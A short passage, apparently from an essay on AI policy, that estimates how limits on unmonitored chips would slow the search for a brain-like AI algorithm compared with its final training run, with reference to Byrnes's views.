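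If a brain-like algorithm shows its advantage only at 10^22 FLOP, sixteen H100s would need 18 days for each trial and about half a century for a thousand trials. The limit on unmonitored chips would then slow the search for the algorithm far more than it would slow the final training run. If the advantage shows on a single gaming card, no rule about chips would slow the search much, and only the restrictions on research that Byrnes considers hopeless could slow it.
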